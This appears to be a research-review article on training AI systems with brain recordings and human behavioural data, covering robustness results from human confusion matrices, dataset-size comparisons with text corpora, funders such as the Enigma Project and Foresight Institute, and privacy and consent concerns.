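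The information a brain signal adds to an annotator's choice can be small even when the signal is real. Suppose an annotator picks the answer people would prefer on reflection 90% of the time, while a brain signal points to it 70% of the time and errs independently. Once the annotator has chosen, the signal adds about 0.04 bits. A second independent annotator, as reliable as the first, would add 0.21 bits, about five times as much, and would not need a headset. The benefit of recording a brain signal therefore has to be compared with the benefit of adding a second annotator. The numbers in this example are invented, and a signal that revealed something people could not report would do better.

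Behavioural data can already do some of what researchers want from recordings. Anand and Krithivasan (2026), in *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks*, used 48,689 answers from an earlier online experiment. Each participant briefly saw a picture, then chose which of two others showed the same kind of object. The answers produced a confusion matrix, a table of how often people mistook each of 52 categories for each of the others. Anand and Krithivasan then fine-tuned image classifiers with the loss

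(1 − α)L_task + αL_human,

where L_human measures how far the network's probabilities are from the human ones for that category. With α = 0.2, the network learned mainly from the correct labels but also learned which mistakes are natural for people. The table shows its accuracy at the highest level of each kind of noise:

| Training | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
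| Ordinary | 47% | 44% | 43% |
| With human confusions | 66% | 67% | 47% |
| With noisy training images | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| With both | 100% | 100% | 98% |

The noisy training images contained only salt-and-pepper noise, so the other two columns show results on noise that the networks were not trained on. Training on noisy images helped much more than the human data did, but it also involved 40 passes through the data instead of 6.

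Mineault and colleagues list a gain of 22.5 percentage points under Gaussian noise for the classifier regularized with mouse recordings in 2019. The 19-point gain here is similar, though the networks, pictures and noise levels differ. The mouse experiment needed surgery, a microscope and recordings from thousands of neurons, while the human data here were yes-or-no results that would fit into about 6 kilobytes.

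Anand and Krithivasan did not test adversarial attacks, compare behavioural with neural data, or include a shuffle control, such as a scrambled confusion matrix. Their closest controls spread a fixed probability over the wrong categories and did worse than ordinary training, but those controls also used a different loss. When a large vision network supplied the confusions instead of people, the gain was only about 3 points, on a different and much larger set of images.

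Richer behavioural data can also make a network more like the brain. Mineault and colleagues describe an experiment in which people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognizing it. Networks trained to attend to the same parts became more robust to adversarial attacks and better matched the responses of neurons in monkey IT, even though they were not trained on neural recordings.

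Donoso (2026), in *Toward brain-trained humanoid robots*, suggests that robots learning from human demonstrations should give less weight to actions during which the demonstrator's brain showed uncertainty. The weight would be 1 − σ(B), where B is the uncertainty signal, so an action with B = 2 would count for 0.12 and one with B = −2 for 0.88. But pauses and corrective movements also reveal uncertainty, and researchers could also ask the demonstrator. Donoso says the neural signal would have to outperform such measures, or work across many tasks without a new measure for each. A direct comparison would be a good first experiment, since the same session could provide all of these measures.

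### Neural data and text

The largest neural datasets are much smaller than the text datasets used to train language models. OmniMouse had more than 150 billion measurements. The Enigma Project, which includes some of the same researchers, has more than 200 billion data points from over 300 mice, according to Stanford's *Marlowe Computing Spotlight*. The companies with the strongest language models rarely publish how much text they use, but Alibaba reported training Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which is 180 to 240 times the number of data points in these neural datasets.

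This ratio understates the difference, because many of the neural measurements were taken at the same moment. OmniMouse's 150 billion measurements cover 2.3 million neurons, or about 65,000 measurements per neuron. At 6 to 14 measurements a second, each session lasted roughly one to three hours, and all 323 sessions together lasted about 400 to 1,000 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 1.8 billion hours to read 36 trillion tokens, which is roughly two to four million times as long as the recordings.

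Neither ratio is a fair measure of what a model could learn. A text token is usually part of a word that someone chose deliberately, whereas a neural measurement is one noisy reading from one cell, and thousands of neighbouring cells respond to the same video frame. Recording more neurons gives a better estimate of how similar two pictures appear to the mouse, but only new pictures provide new comparisons. However, text contains only what people put into words, so it reveals little about how a brain processes an image.

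Human recordings are more relevant to language and values, but the available ones are often unsuitable. Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of freely available neural data. The largest share by time comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, who were typically recorded continuously for about a week while doctors monitored them for seizures. Few of those hours were recorded while a person was judging an answer or solving a problem.

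Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging and every 5.2 years with electrodes. If brain datasets grew at the same rates and text datasets did not grow, closing a 240-fold gap between them would take about 13 years with imaging and 41 with electrodes. But brain data may not need to catch up, because both proposals would use it to adjust models that have already learned from text. Brain-tuning measurably changed speech models with only 6.4 hours of stories.

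### The case for brain data in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI models trained without brain recordings have solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the case for using brain signals to teach models to reason. Donoso also hopes for more trustworthy reasoning, but a model that imitates human doubt is not necessarily easier to check.

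Robustness is a better reason to train on brain data. Mineault and colleagues report that the best defences against adversarial images need enormous amounts of computation and still leave models less robust than people. Data efficiency is another, since people can recognize a new kind of object after seeing very few examples. Behavioural data are further along than neural data here too. Mineault and colleagues cite vision models that learned better from few examples after training on people's judgements of which pictures are alike.

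Giving AI human-like values is the most ambitious reason for training on brain data and has the least evidence behind it. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are open to manipulation, so they recommend copying selected abilities, such as robust perception and cooperation, instead of whole minds. It is difficult to select what a model learns when its reward signal comes from the brain. A smoker who wants to quit may still have a strong brain response to a cigarette, and a model trained on that response would learn the craving rather than the wish to quit.

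### Projects and funders

The Enigma Project, led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias, is building foundation models of the mouse and primate brain. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes models of about a billion parameters that learn from neural activity, video and behaviour together. The interview in the *Spotlight* mentions several billion parameters and training on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. The project mainly aims to understand the brain, but the team also hopes to find designs for more efficient computer vision. The Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias, Ph.D* lists more efficient, more interpretable AI among Tolias's aims.

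Tolias is also an author of the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues. Three of its other authors, including Mineault, were affiliated with the Amaranth Foundation. The roadmap recommends more spending on recording technology and large neural datasets, which is the kind of work Tolias does, so the recommendation is not disinterested. That is no reason to dismiss the roadmap's estimates, and its authors are frank about weak results.

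Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on emerging technologies, has invited proposals for fine-tuning AI models to match brain activity and for "lo-fi" brain emulations, which would imitate how human thinking works without reproducing the brain's full structure. Its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* calls for projects that use fMRI, EEG and behavioural data to bring AI closer to human values and reasoning, and for tests of whether this works. A more recent call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, has a deadline of 31 October 2026 and includes neuroscience in a broader programme on using AI for science.

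Among large companies, Meta has released TRIBE v2 and its code. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents the model mainly as a way to test theories about the brain without human subjects, but also mentions using insights from the brain to build better AI. Neither goes as far as training a commercial language model on brain recordings.

### Privacy

Donoso says that training AI on human brain data would almost certainly require stronger consent procedures than ordinary training data does, as well as clear rules on security, anonymity and ownership. Most people in existing datasets took part in scientific or medical research. Training a foundation model on their scans is a different purpose, and Donoso calls for a new assessment of the risks.

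Removing names from brain recordings may not be enough to protect the people recorded, because brain activity differs between people and researchers have used these differences to identify individuals. A brain dataset also covers far fewer people than a collection of web pages, so each person contributes a larger share of what the model learns.

Donoso values brain signals partly because they are automatic and people do not filter them, but this also makes consent difficult. Annotators can choose what to write down but not which reactions an EEG headset picks up. When they consent at the start of a session, they therefore agree to share information that they cannot foresee and may not even be aware of. Because brain activity comes before an action and could help predict it, Donoso calls for strong measures to protect freedom of thought.

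The concern would extend beyond paid annotators if Donoso's longer-term ideas were carried out. Donoso imagines people wearing neural interfaces while they play games or talk to an AI model. The model would adapt to signs of stress or curiosity, and people's reactions would become new training data. Many more people would then supply brain data, as users of a product rather than participants in a study.
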